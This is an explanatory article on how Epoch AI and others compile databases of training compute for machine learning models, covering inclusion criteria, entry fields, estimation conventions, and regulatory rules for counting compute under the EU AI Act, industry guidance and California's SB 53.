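# Compiling and maintaining databases of training compute for machine learning systems

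## What training compute databases record and where they came from

A training compute database lists machine learning models and, for as many as possible, the amount of calculation used to train each one. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the largest public one, with over 3,700 models going back to 1950. Most published statements about how fast AI training is growing rely on its data.

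### Training and its units

A machine learning model uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Training sets these parameters automatically, usually starting from roughly random values. A computer runs some training examples through the model, compares the results with the right answers, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions and repeats the process with the next examples. After enough rounds, the model also does well on inputs that were not in the training data.

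Language models are trained on text, which developers split into tokens, units often no longer than a fragment of a word. The models are usually trained to predict the next token. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Every token passes through the model during training, so adding parameters or tokens increases the amount of arithmetic.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of chip speed, the number of operations per second. The GTX 580, a graphics chip from the early 2010s, has a theoretical peak of about 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, so a day at that peak would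 come to roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Some older sources express training compute as a speed multiplied by a time. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) uses the petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day, or about 10²⁰ operations.

Epoch follows a few conventions when counting operations. Chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step, which Epoch counts as two FLOP. For old models that worked with whole numbers, it counts whole-number operations instead. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains in its notes to Epoch's figures that Epoch does not adjust for precision. An operation on 16-bit numbers therefore counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips process 16-bit numbers faster. OpenAI had also ignored precision in 2018 and admitted that this made "FLOP" a slight misnomer.

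The total covers the training of the finished model, including any fine-tuning (further training on more specific data). It excludes the compute used to run the model for users. It also excludes trial runs and failed attempts because, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), researchers generally do not report compute that did not contribute directly to the final model. A figure in the database is therefore lower than the compute the developer used for the whole project, by an amount that outsiders usually cannot work out.

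The figures vary widely. Epoch AI lists 6.9 × 10⁵ FLOP for the Perceptron Mark I, an early neural network from 1957, while AlexNet, an image classifier built at the University of Toronto in 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need eight days to match the Perceptron's total and about 15 billion years to match AlexNet's. At the start of December 2026, the highest estimate was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data, or two billion times AlexNet's figure. People in the field tend to describe such gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. There are nearly twelve between the Perceptron and AlexNet, and a little over nine between AlexNet and GPT-6 Astra.

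### Why anyone writes it down

Better algorithms, more data and more compute all drive AI progress, but OpenAI's 2018 analysis focused on compute because compute is "unusually quantifiable", while the other two are hard to track. Later work has mostly given the same reason. OpenAI measured the operations used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data center, because it considered that number the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

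A count of operations can also be applied to any machine learning system. Epoch's table lists a checkers program that IBM researchers wrote in 1959 (4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP) in the same column as the language models of the 2020s. Test scores can't be used this way, because playing checkers and labelling photographs have no common scale, and a test that every model fails in one decade may be trivial in the next.

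Training compute is worth recording because it is related to what models can do. Researchers who study "scaling laws" find that, within a family of models that share a design and differ in size, errors fall along fairly smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grow together. The relation is much less consistent across different tasks. InfoQ's *MIT Researchers Investigate Deep Learning's Computational Burden* (2021) describes curves of performance against compute that a team led by Neil Thompson of MIT fitted for several tasks. In recognizing images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate would take about 500 times the compute. For object detection and machine translation, compute rose with about the 50th power of performance.

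The relation between compute and performance also changes over time, because better algorithms achieve more with the same amount of compute. Thompson's team equated three years of algorithmic improvement with a tenfold increase in computing power. A 2020 model and a 2026 model with equal compute figures therefore shouldn't be treated as equally capable, and a compute figure is best read as a measure of what went into a model.

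Forecasters use training compute because its long and fairly regular history makes it natural to extrapolate. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra, who asked when the computation available to train an AI system would match that of the human brain. According to Our World in Data, Cotra's forecast drew on the long-run trend in training compute. The first version, in 2020, gave a 50% chance of "transformative" AI by around 2050, and an update moved the date to 2040. Regulators use training compute too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

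### From a list of 15 systems to a database

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, published *AI and compute* in May 2018. Its chart showed 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. To be included, a system had to be fairly well known, have used a lot of compute for its time, and have enough published detail for an estimate. OpenAI printed many of the calculations in an appendix, so outsiders could redo them. A later addendum extended the data back to the perceptron. The list was still only part of a blog post, and others had to extend it. The researcher Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models in 2021.

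Epoch's database has a separate origin, in a spreadsheet of parameter counts that Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos started. In a post asking for volunteers, Sevilla conceded that parameter count was "hardly the most important metric" about a system and that training compute and dataset size were more interesting, but parameter counts were easy to work out from a paper. The sheet then had over 100 entries. He asked volunteers for about an hour a week, and anyone who could compute the number of parameters of an image-recognition network from its description was qualified. He said the rules for what belonged in the sheet were not yet well defined.

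The two released the parameter data with Juan Felipe Cerón in 2021. The data covered 139 systems, according to Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. They also used the release to ask for help again. Sevilla explained on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that recruits would come to weekly meetings, read assigned papers and record what they found.

The spreadsheet grew to include compute and dataset sizes as well as parameter counts, and became "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning". Its first large study of compute was *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), published early in 2022. The study assembled 123 "milestone" systems with an estimate of training compute for each, and fitted growth trends that differed from OpenAI's. Its six authors came from five universities and a research centre. They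 used OpenAI's two methods of estimating compute and, with permission, included parts of three other collections: Akronomicon, a leaderboard of very large models; AI Tracker, which recorded what models could do; and Computer Progress.

Computer Progress is the website of Thompson's group, which included researchers from Yonsei University and the University of Brasilia. To study how much performance a given amount of compute yields, the group went through 1,058 deep learning papers and extracted, where it could, the model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) and the compute used to reach that score. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), the paper behind the site, argued that deep learning's demand for computing power would soon constrain it in many applications. The MIT collection is therefore organized around benchmarks and includes many ordinary papers, whereas Sevilla's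 group looked for the landmarks of each period.

The two efforts are separate but connected. Computer Progress provided data for the 2022 study and now presents that study on its front page, next to the MIT group's work. Thompson also advised Epoch when it started.

Epoch AI started within months of the study. It announced itself in 2022 with seven founders, who were the study's six authors and a software engineer, Edu Roldán. Its *2022 impact report* dates the founding to April of that year, while a more recent description on its website gives 2021, when the spreadsheet was still a volunteer project. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave Epoch AI $1.96 million, and by early 2023 it had 13 staff. The founders wanted to work out when and how AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution would arrive. They saw gathering data on past trends as one half of that work and building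 forecasting models as the other.

The spreadsheet grew from a side project into an institution, and its list of contributors grew with it. It credited nine people at the time of the 2022 study. A later version of Epoch AI's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022) thanks twenty employees and collaborators.

The number of models has grown faster still, but Epoch's announced totals do not all count the same thing. In October 2023 Epoch AI reported over 700 models, all of them "notable", meaning they met criteria such as advancing the state of the art or being highly cited. The present total of over 3,700 covers every model in the database. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), staff added some of the additional models after coming across them during other research, such as work on AI for biology. In December 2026 the database had 1,102 notable models, about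 half of which had no figure for training compute, so trend lines rest on far fewer than 3,700 compute figures.

### Who reuses whose data

Epoch's data is free, and anyone may copy and republish it with credit, so the same numbers appear in many places under other names. The download file changes daily.

Our World in Data, which publishes charts on long-run global trends, has used the dataset since 2022. Before then, the dataset belonged to no institution. The site's current chart of training compute credits Epoch as the source, "with major processing by Our World in Data", which includes sorting models by whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch estimated it. Neither Our World in Data nor Stanford University's annual survey of the field produces its own compute estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a copy of Epoch's data from 12 February 2026 for its charts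 of notable models and their compute, and it warns that a hand-picked collection is "not a census of all AI models".

The upward curves shown by Epoch, Our World in Data and the AI Index therefore all come from one dataset, so their agreement is no evidence that the estimates are right. Where they differ, the reason may simply be that they were updated at different times. For example, the description on Epoch's website still listed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, when Our World in Data's chart already showed GPT-6 Astra at nearly twice that.

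Some figures in a database can be older than the database itself. OpenAI's 2018 appendix puts AlexNet's training compute at 470 petaFLOP (4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP). Epoch AI's entry has exactly that value, and Our World in Data used it again in 2022 to show how much training compute had grown. The factors OpenAI printed for AlexNet multiply to 486 petaFLOP, so the later figures were probably copied rather than recalculated. Epoch did not copy all of OpenAI's figures. For Seq2Seq, a translation model that Google researchers published in 2014, OpenAI counted 7.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and Epoch now lists 5.6 × 10¹⁹, nearly eight times as many.

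## How a model is admitted and what its entry contains

Epoch AI's staff find new models by following news coverage, releases from the main AI labs and benchmark results, according to *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation. A program also searches the web every week through Google's search service, and staff add other models by hand, according to the database's main page. Older models came from literature reviews, histories of the field, highly cited conference papers, the bibliographies of notable papers and suggestions from contributors. Staff also drew on other people's lists. In *Acknowledgements*, Owen and Rahman thank the compilers of eleven of these, including the researcher Stella Biderman, who kept a directory of language models.

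### How staff search

In *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), Rahman, Owen and You of Epoch describe their search for every model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. They used Papers With Code, a site that linked research papers to their code and ranked models on benchmarks. They examined the top model on every benchmark there with over 100 submitted results, because the models with the most training compute tend to score best. They also checked every model on the site with at least a billion parameters. Finally, they pulled a list of models with at least a billion parameters and over 100 downloads from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models.

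The team worried that English-language media would miss models from other countries, so they searched in 15 more languages. In each language, they searched for three to six AI keywords on a search engine popular with its speakers and reviewed the top 100 results. Chinese was among the most productive languages, and Baidu searches for terms such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models new to the team. Searches of the academic literature found no large model that the other methods had missed.

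The result was 81 models above the threshold and another 86 that might be above it. Epoch then automated the foreign-language searches. The program covers five of the 15 languages each month, and Epoch aims to find any model within three months of its release.

Any search of this kind will miss some models. Some companies sell products, such as the cybersecurity suite Darktrace, without giving technical details. Others offer a chatbot that may run on another company's model. Rahman and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether EinsteinGPT ran on Salesforce's own model or one from OpenAI. A lab may also train a large model and never announce it.

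### Delays and uneven coverage

Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases, such as GPT-4, within days, though the database's main page gives a window of two weeks for major models. Less prominent models can take months.

The delay makes the count for the most recent year too low. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025, fewer than for 2024, but it used a copy of Epoch's data from only six weeks after the year ended, so some of the decline may disappear as staff add the remaining models. Stanford HAI warns that its yearly totals may not match those in earlier editions, because Epoch keeps adding new and historic models.

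Coverage also varies by period and field. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, the fields and period Epoch AI considers most thoroughly covered. It had 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018. Only 215 models in any field dated from before 2010, and most of those came from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. The early entries are therefore largely models that later writers thought worth remembering, while the recent entries also include many ordinary models.

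### Three tests for admission

A model must meet three criteria to enter the database. Reliable documentation must show that it exists and is relevant to machine learning. It must have a learning component, so a program that only follows hand-written rules doesn't qualify. Somebody must also have trained it, which excludes designs that exist only on paper.

None of the tests asks whether the model is important. Epoch handles that with a label, "notable", which it gives to a model that meets at least one of these criteria:

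- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance;
- historical significance;
- equal importance on some other ground, at the discretion of Epoch's staff.

The cost threshold is $1 million until a model costs more than $100 million. After that, it is 1% of the highest cost so far, so it rises with each new record.

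A model counts as state of the art if it was probably the best in existence at a task of genuine interest. Staff normally look for a top score on a recognized benchmark. A benchmark is recognized if it has 100 citations, has ten submissions from at least three research groups, or is presented as a key result in a paper from a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff sometimes accept other evidence. GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, counts as state of the art because of a comparison with other models on a weather database, although the database isn't itself a benchmark.

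The criterion of historical significance exists because many early neural networks did worse than rival methods but still shaped later work. Staff look for evidence of this influence in textbooks, reviews and the citations of later notable models. They can also admit models at their discretion, for example one that offers the best performance for its cost on an important task but not the best performance overall. Citations, costs and users can be counted, at least in principle, but the remaining criteria need judgment, so two careful compilers could produce different lists.

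In one of its four published example decisions, Epoch admits *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's 2015 paper on a system that learned to play Atari games. The paper clearly qualifies because its model learned, is well documented and advanced the state of the art, and the paper has over 5,000 citations. Epoch also admits the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a machine that Marvin Minsky helped to build in the early 1950s. The machine has no paper of its own, but other sources confirm that it existed, and it was one of the first neural learning systems. Minsky's doctoral thesis on the theory of such machines is also historically significant, but Epoch excludes it because it reports no trained model.

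The last example fits the written rules less well. *Scaling scaling laws with board games* trained small models to study how performance changes with scale. Epoch rejects it because it meets no notability criterion, since it has few citations, used little compute and didn't attempt a record. But notability isn't one of the three admission tests, and the board-game models would pass all three. Only 1,128 of the 3,731 models in the database in November 2026 met a notability criterion, according to Epoch AI's *Records*, the page that defines the fields. The example was probably written when the documentation covered only notable models, which was the case until July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. At that time, "include" would have meant inclusion among the notable models.

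### The citation threshold

The citation threshold used to be 1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, a manual for contributors last edited in early 2024. By mid-2026 the documentation gave 5,000, but the database's main page still gave 1,000. The changelog doesn't mention the change, so users can't tell from it when the threshold rose or whether staff removed the label from models that no longer qualified.

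Under the new rule, a model whose paper has 3,000 citations must qualify in some other way, such as by setting a benchmark record or having a million users. The notable list grew despite the stricter rule because Epoch kept finding more models. It had over 800 models in October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), and about 1,100 two years later.

The higher threshold probably hurts recent academic work most. A new paper has had little time to collect 5,000 citations, and university researchers rarely spend $1 million on a training run or attract a million monthly users. Companies' models can qualify through cost and users even without a published paper. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 came from industry and one from academia. The criteria may well exaggerate companies' lead, although companies train nearly all of the largest models.

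Because citations accumulate, the same rule can also make a 2016 model notable in 2026. Two versions of the notable list therefore contain slightly different groups of models, even for years that ended long ago.

### Notable, frontier and large-scale models

Users can download the whole database or view one of several overlapping subsets, of which the notable models are the best known. Epoch counts 1,128 notable models, slightly more than the 1,102 that Our World in Data gave at about the same time. In 2024 Epoch hid entries from its notable list if they were unreviewed, known to be wrong or marked for exclusion from statistics. A similar filter could explain the difference.

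"Large-scale" models are those trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute of GPT-3. Because this threshold is fixed, the group grows quickly as that much compute becomes affordable, and it went from 81 confirmed models in April 2024 to 127 by October. Epoch also flags models that may have reached the threshold but lack a compute figure. To find them in 2024, Rahman and colleagues started with models published since 2022 whose compute was unknown. They removed those with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points, along with models fine-tuned from other models, and inspected the rest by hand. In November 2026, 521 entries were flagged as above or possibly above the threshold.

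The threshold for "frontier" models changes over time, because a model qualifies if it was among the largest by training compute when its developer released it. Epoch AI's pages give different cutoffs. The overview of the database, as of June 2026, gives the top 10, as does its main page, but the list of field definitions from November gives the top 5. According to the changelog, Epoch "clarified" the criterion in May 2025, but no details are given.

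A model that ranked seventh in training compute on its release date counts as frontier under one definition but not under the top-5 definition. The database flags only 138 models as frontier, so dropping a few could change estimates of how fast the frontier is moving. Working out the ranking from the compute column is safer than relying on the flag without checking which rule produced it.

The full list has a different problem, because its contents partly reflect which projects Epoch undertook. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes 368 models trained on biological data. Staff found most of these models in a literature review, and Sentinel Bio funded the work. Only 45 of the 368 met a notability criterion in June 2025. A large number of biology models in a chart of all models by field therefore wouldn't mean that biologists had become more active.

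### What an entry contains

Epoch illustrates its fields with Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023 and documented unusually well. The table lists the main fields, Llama 2-70B's value for each, and how many entries had that field filled in in November 2026.

| Field | Meaning | Llama 2-70B | Entries with a value (of 3,731) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication date | Date of publication, announcement or release | 18 July 2023 | 3,718 (nearly 100%) |
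| Organization | Developer or developers | Meta AI | 3,656 (98%) |
| Parameters | Number of adjustable numbers | 70 billion | 2,377 (64%) |
| Epochs | Passes through the training data | 1 | 809 (22%) |
| Training hardware | Type of chip | Nvidia A100 | 1,199 (32%) |
| Hardware quantity | Number of chips | 1,000 | 860 (23%) |
| Training time | Hours from start to finish | 1,728 | 558 (15%) |
| Utilization | Share of the chips' peak speed | 0.42 | 63 (2%) |
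| Training compute | Total operations, in FLOP | About 8 × 10²³ | 1,429 (38%) |
| Estimation method | How staff got the compute figure | Hardware, operation counting | 1,449 (39%) |
| Training cost | Estimated cost in 2023 dollars | $1.1 million | 225 (6%) |
| Confidence | Epoch's grade for uncertainty | Confident | 3,535 (95%) |
| Notes | Evidence and working | Quotations and calculations | 1,690 (45%) |

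The database identifies each row by the model's name, so each name must be unique. If staff know only the month of publication, they enter the 15th; if they know only the year, they enter 1 July. An early model's date can be wrong by up to six months, which hardly matters in a record of more than seventy years. Staff also standardize the names of organizations, so that "University of California, Berkeley" becomes "UC Berkeley". They keep Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind separate, so anyone who wants Google's total has to combine them. A paper counts as a collaboration between industry and academia if at least 30% of its authors come from each.

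Dataset size is harder to record consistently, because models learn from different kinds of data. Epoch's 2025 biology documentation gives a unit for each kind of task, including images for image classifiers, words for language models, and time steps for systems that learn by trial and error. The GPT-3 paper lists 499 billion tokens of text. Staff multiply that by 0.75, the usual number of English words per token, and enter 374 billion words. For Mandarin, Japanese and Korean, they assume one word per token. An image-captioning dataset with 82,783 pictures and five captions for each counts as 413,915 examples.

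The dataset size counts only distinct examples. If a developer trained on the same data four times, the entry lists the size of one pass and has a 4 in the "epochs" field. To recalculate a language model's training compute, a reader has to multiply the two fields and convert words to tokens. For English text, a word count is a quarter lower than a token count. Stanford HAI labels its 2026 chart of Epoch's dataset sizes in tokens, so Epoch may have since switched from words to tokens, or the label may be imprecise.

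Training time is measured in wall-clock hours, so ten chips running for one hour count as one hour. It includes every phase of training. For Llama 2-70B, 1,000 chips times 1,728 hours gives 1.73 million chip-hours, close to the 1.72 million that Meta reported. For a model fine-tuned from a published one, Epoch leaves out the base model's training time, but its rules include the base model's compute in the compute figure. Dividing compute by time would then make the chips look much faster than they were.

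The database has two fields for utilization. The first, filled in for 63 entries, counts only the operations that contributed to training the model. The second, filled in for 25, is based on the measured speed of the hardware and includes operations that had no effect on the finished model. Epoch prefers the first. Few developers report either, so staff usually have to assume a utilization when they estimate compute from hardware.

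Some values are calculated from other fields in the entry. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a formula for the power a training run drew, which multiplies the number of chips by the power of each chip, by 1.82 for the servers around them, and by a factor for cooling and the building's other needs. This last factor falls from 1.23 in 2008 to 1.08 in 2025. For Llama 2-70B, 1,000 A100 chips at 400 watts each come to about 796 kilowatts. Epoch applies the same 1.82 to every model trained on more than one chip, although it took the figure from a server for Nvidia's H100, which came out after the A100.

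A second field gives the method behind the compute figure, which can be a developer's report, operation counting, hardware, cost or benchmark scores. About twenty more entries have a method than have a compute figure, so some entries seem to be unfinished. Far more entries have a confidence grade than have either, because the grade applies to the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, ignoring blanks. An entry can therefore be graded "Confident" without having a compute figure.

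Only about 550 of the 1,429 compute figures belong to notable models. Including the other models gives a study more data points, but those models were collected less systematically.

### What the compute figure includes

Some papers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, but Epoch follows chipmakers and counts it as two FLOP. Staff double those papers' figures before entering them, so a correct entry may be twice the figure in the original paper.

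Epoch doesn't adjust for numerical precision, but it has started to record number formats, which the 2024 guide said it did not track. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* explains that a language model now does the labelling. Epoch started with 837 notable models from 2008 to 2025 and collected links to their technical reports and, where possible, their code. The language model then interpreted passages from these, chose a label for each model and cited its evidence. On a test set of 192 models, 4% of the labels were wrong. Users can therefore separate 16-bit from 32-bit training themselves, but only for models whose developers disclosed enough to label.

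For a model built on an existing one, Epoch's rule is to include the compute used to train the base model. This makes sense for comparing models, since a small amount of extra training can turn a large model into a different product, which would otherwise appear to have taken almost no compute. But it makes the sum of the compute column an unreliable estimate of how much computing the industry has done, because the sum counts a base model's training again for every model built on it. The database names a base model for 709 entries.

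Epoch's documentation is less clear about fine-tuning. The field definition describes training compute as the total of pretraining (the main phase of training, on a large general dataset) and fine-tuning. The estimation page says that the total includes pretraining and any base models, and that fine-tuning compute goes "in its associated column". The two are compatible if that column lists compute already counted in the total. But someone entering data could reasonably read the estimation page as an instruction to leave fine-tuning out of the total.

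The sample entry in Epoch's biology documentation doesn't settle whether the training compute figure includes fine-tuning. The entry lists 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute and 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of fine-tuning compute for DNABERT, a model trained on human DNA. Fine-tuning is less than a two-thousandth of the total, so the rounded figure would be the same either way. The calculation in the notes covers only DNABERT's own pretraining. It leaves out the compute for SciBERT, which the entry names as the base model, so staff don't seem to have followed the rule about base models here. Including fine-tuning could noticeably change the total for a model whose developer used a large share of its compute after pretraining. Only 260 entries have a separate fine-tuning figure that would let a user correct for this.

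Developers often release a model in several sizes, or publish several checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. Epoch usually enters the version that used the most compute and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. The Llama 2 family ranges from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the 70-billion version is the example above. In 2024, staff could also mark smaller versions for exclusion from statistical analysis, so that one design with six sizes didn't count six times. The resulting trends describe the largest models that developers built, which may be much larger than the typical model that people download and run.

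### Keeping entries up to date

Staff add entries almost every day, according to Epoch AI's *Database updates*. The database grew from 3,545 models in mid-June 2026 to 3,731 in November, or slightly more than one a day. Some additions are new releases, and others are older models that staff have only just identified as notable.

A new entry usually starts with whatever is easy to find in public sources. The compute figure often comes later because working it out takes time. A blank in the compute column can therefore mean either that the developer disclosed too little or that nobody at Epoch has done the calculation yet, and readers can't tell which from the blank alone.

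At the start of each month, a program updates citation counts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. Staff enter counts by hand for papers that Semantic Scholar doesn't list. Epoch used to take the counts from Google Scholar, until Google stopped allowing automated queries. 1,484 entries have a citation count, and the rest can't qualify as notable through citations unless somebody adds a count.

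Users can download the data as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open. The file is updated daily, and more recent changes can be exported from the table on the website. The interactive chart shows fewer models than the file because it leaves out those without a value to plot. Updates change old entries as well as adding new ones, so researchers who want their results to be reproducible should keep a copy of the version they used.

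The 2024 guide describes a more open process than the current documentation does. Staff and contractors added new models directly to the database through an internal form. Outside volunteers used a public form, and the database manager, then Robi Rahman, reviewed their submissions before adding them. Every field, including training compute, was optional except the model's name and publication date, and the reviewer could fill in either of those if it was missing.

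The guide asked contributors who supplied a compute figure to show their calculation, cite the page and table where they found each number, and link to a separate notebook if the calculation had more than about five terms. People who knew of a model but had no details could add its name to a list for the manager to research, and Epoch paid a bounty for identifying missing models. The current documentation asks readers to email suggestions.

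## Compute figures reported by developers

The most direct evidence for an entry is a compute total that the developer published. When a paper reports training compute, Epoch AI's staff enter that figure. If the developer also reports the parameter count and dataset size, the staff grade the entry Confident, because there is little room for error. But developers measure different things and often don't explain which parts of the work they counted.

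### Three published figures

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the model's pretraining. This excludes later fine-tuning and the small models Meta trained to choose the final model's size. The model card published with the model instead gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, those hours would come to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two figures agree if the chips averaged about 35% of their peak speed, which is a normal utilization.

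In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a more detailed breakdown in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, but no FLOP total. Training the open-weight model took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours, and extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000. Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason, took 5,000. DeepSeek stated that the total excludes earlier research and test runs. It also used another of its models, R1, to write some of the post-training data, but gave no separate figure for that work.

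OpenAI disclosed less about gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025. According to the part of the model card about pretraining, "the training run" took 2.1 million H100 hours. OpenAI also trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from the ones that score well, but didn't specify whether the hours include this. At a utilization of 30% to 50%, which Epoch considers typical for large runs, the reported hours amount to 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

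### Why honest figures differ

Two developers could do identical work and publish different totals without either making a mistake, for example because only one counts recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass, which runs the examples through the model, and calculate them again later. Working out the adjustments to the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so repeating the entire forward pass adds about a third to the total. A developer who derives the total from the model's design would normally leave this out, while one who measures the chips' activity might include it.

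Differences between methods can be much larger. *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) includes estimates for eight small, unnamed models. One is a language model with a billion parameters, whose model card lists 370,000 H100 hours. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, the model would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The largest token count among the Commission's other examples is 36 trillion. The chips probably ran well below half their peak speed, or the hours include work that the formula doesn't count. Either way, a developer who counted operations would probably have reported a much lower number for the same model.

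Developers also have to decide what to count as part of a model's training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 1 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, 2 × 10²⁴ to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model), and 1.5 × 10²⁴ on a version that it abandons. It could truthfully report either 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final pretraining run or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP for everything.

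This choice mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, on reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, and on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. All of these can use a lot of compute, and regulations often don't account for them.

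### Official counting rules

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models are the most detailed official attempt to define what counts as training compute. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, they aren't legally binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement. Under their general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

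The reported figure includes the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. A developer that builds on existing parameters must add the compute used to produce them.

The Commission also lists compute that developers may leave out. They don't have to count tests of the finished model, the training of reward models, or recomputation to save memory. They can also leave out research that improved the model only through what people learned from it, which would cover most failed experiments. For a distilled model, they can ignore the training of the parent model, so the reported figure could be very small compared with the compute that the distilled model's abilities ultimately depended on.

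These rules apply when a developer checks whether its model crosses the threshold for "systemic risk". For models below that threshold, the Commission uses a narrower definition, covering only compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. The same model can therefore have two official totals. The larger one can keep growing after release because the Commission treats the developer's later training as part of the same model.

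The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, agrees with the Commission in its *Issue Brief* that operations should count equally at every level of numerical precision and that recomputation shouldn't count. It also leaves out discarded versions and branches, on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. If a product combines separately trained models, such as a chat model and a safety filter, the Forum recommends that the developer report each one separately. The brief doesn't mention synthetic data.

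California has a much shorter rule in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025. The law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

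| Compute used for | European Commission (systemic-risk threshold) | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Not spelled out | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned versions | Left out if only people learned from them | Left out | Not mentioned |
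| Recomputation to save memory | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Separately trained reward models | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned |

Under the Commission's rules, the developer in the earlier example would report 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although the pretraining run alone is below it.

The two sets of guidance also differ in how much imprecision they allow. The European Commission accepts any method as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A reported 1.2 × 10²⁵ could therefore represent anything from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.56 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum allows shortcuts that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring some minor layers of the model. Both margins are much smaller than the factor of three that Epoch allows for a Confident entry, so figures from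 developers that follow either standard would usually be much more accurate than outsiders' estimates.

### Who receives the figures

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk class. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but must supply the evidence.

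The Act also requires technical documentation for general-purpose models below the threshold. *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the Act's annexes, lists training time and computational resources, "e.g. number of floating point operations", among the required contents. According to the *Model Documentation Form*, a template from the EU's code of practice for AI developers, a company gives regulators this information only when the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, asks for it. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless they are in the systemic-risk class.

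Neither route makes compute figures public. The Commission must keep the information it gathers for supervision confidential, partly to protect trade secrets and public security. Database maintainers therefore can't copy a figure from a notification unless the developer also publishes it.

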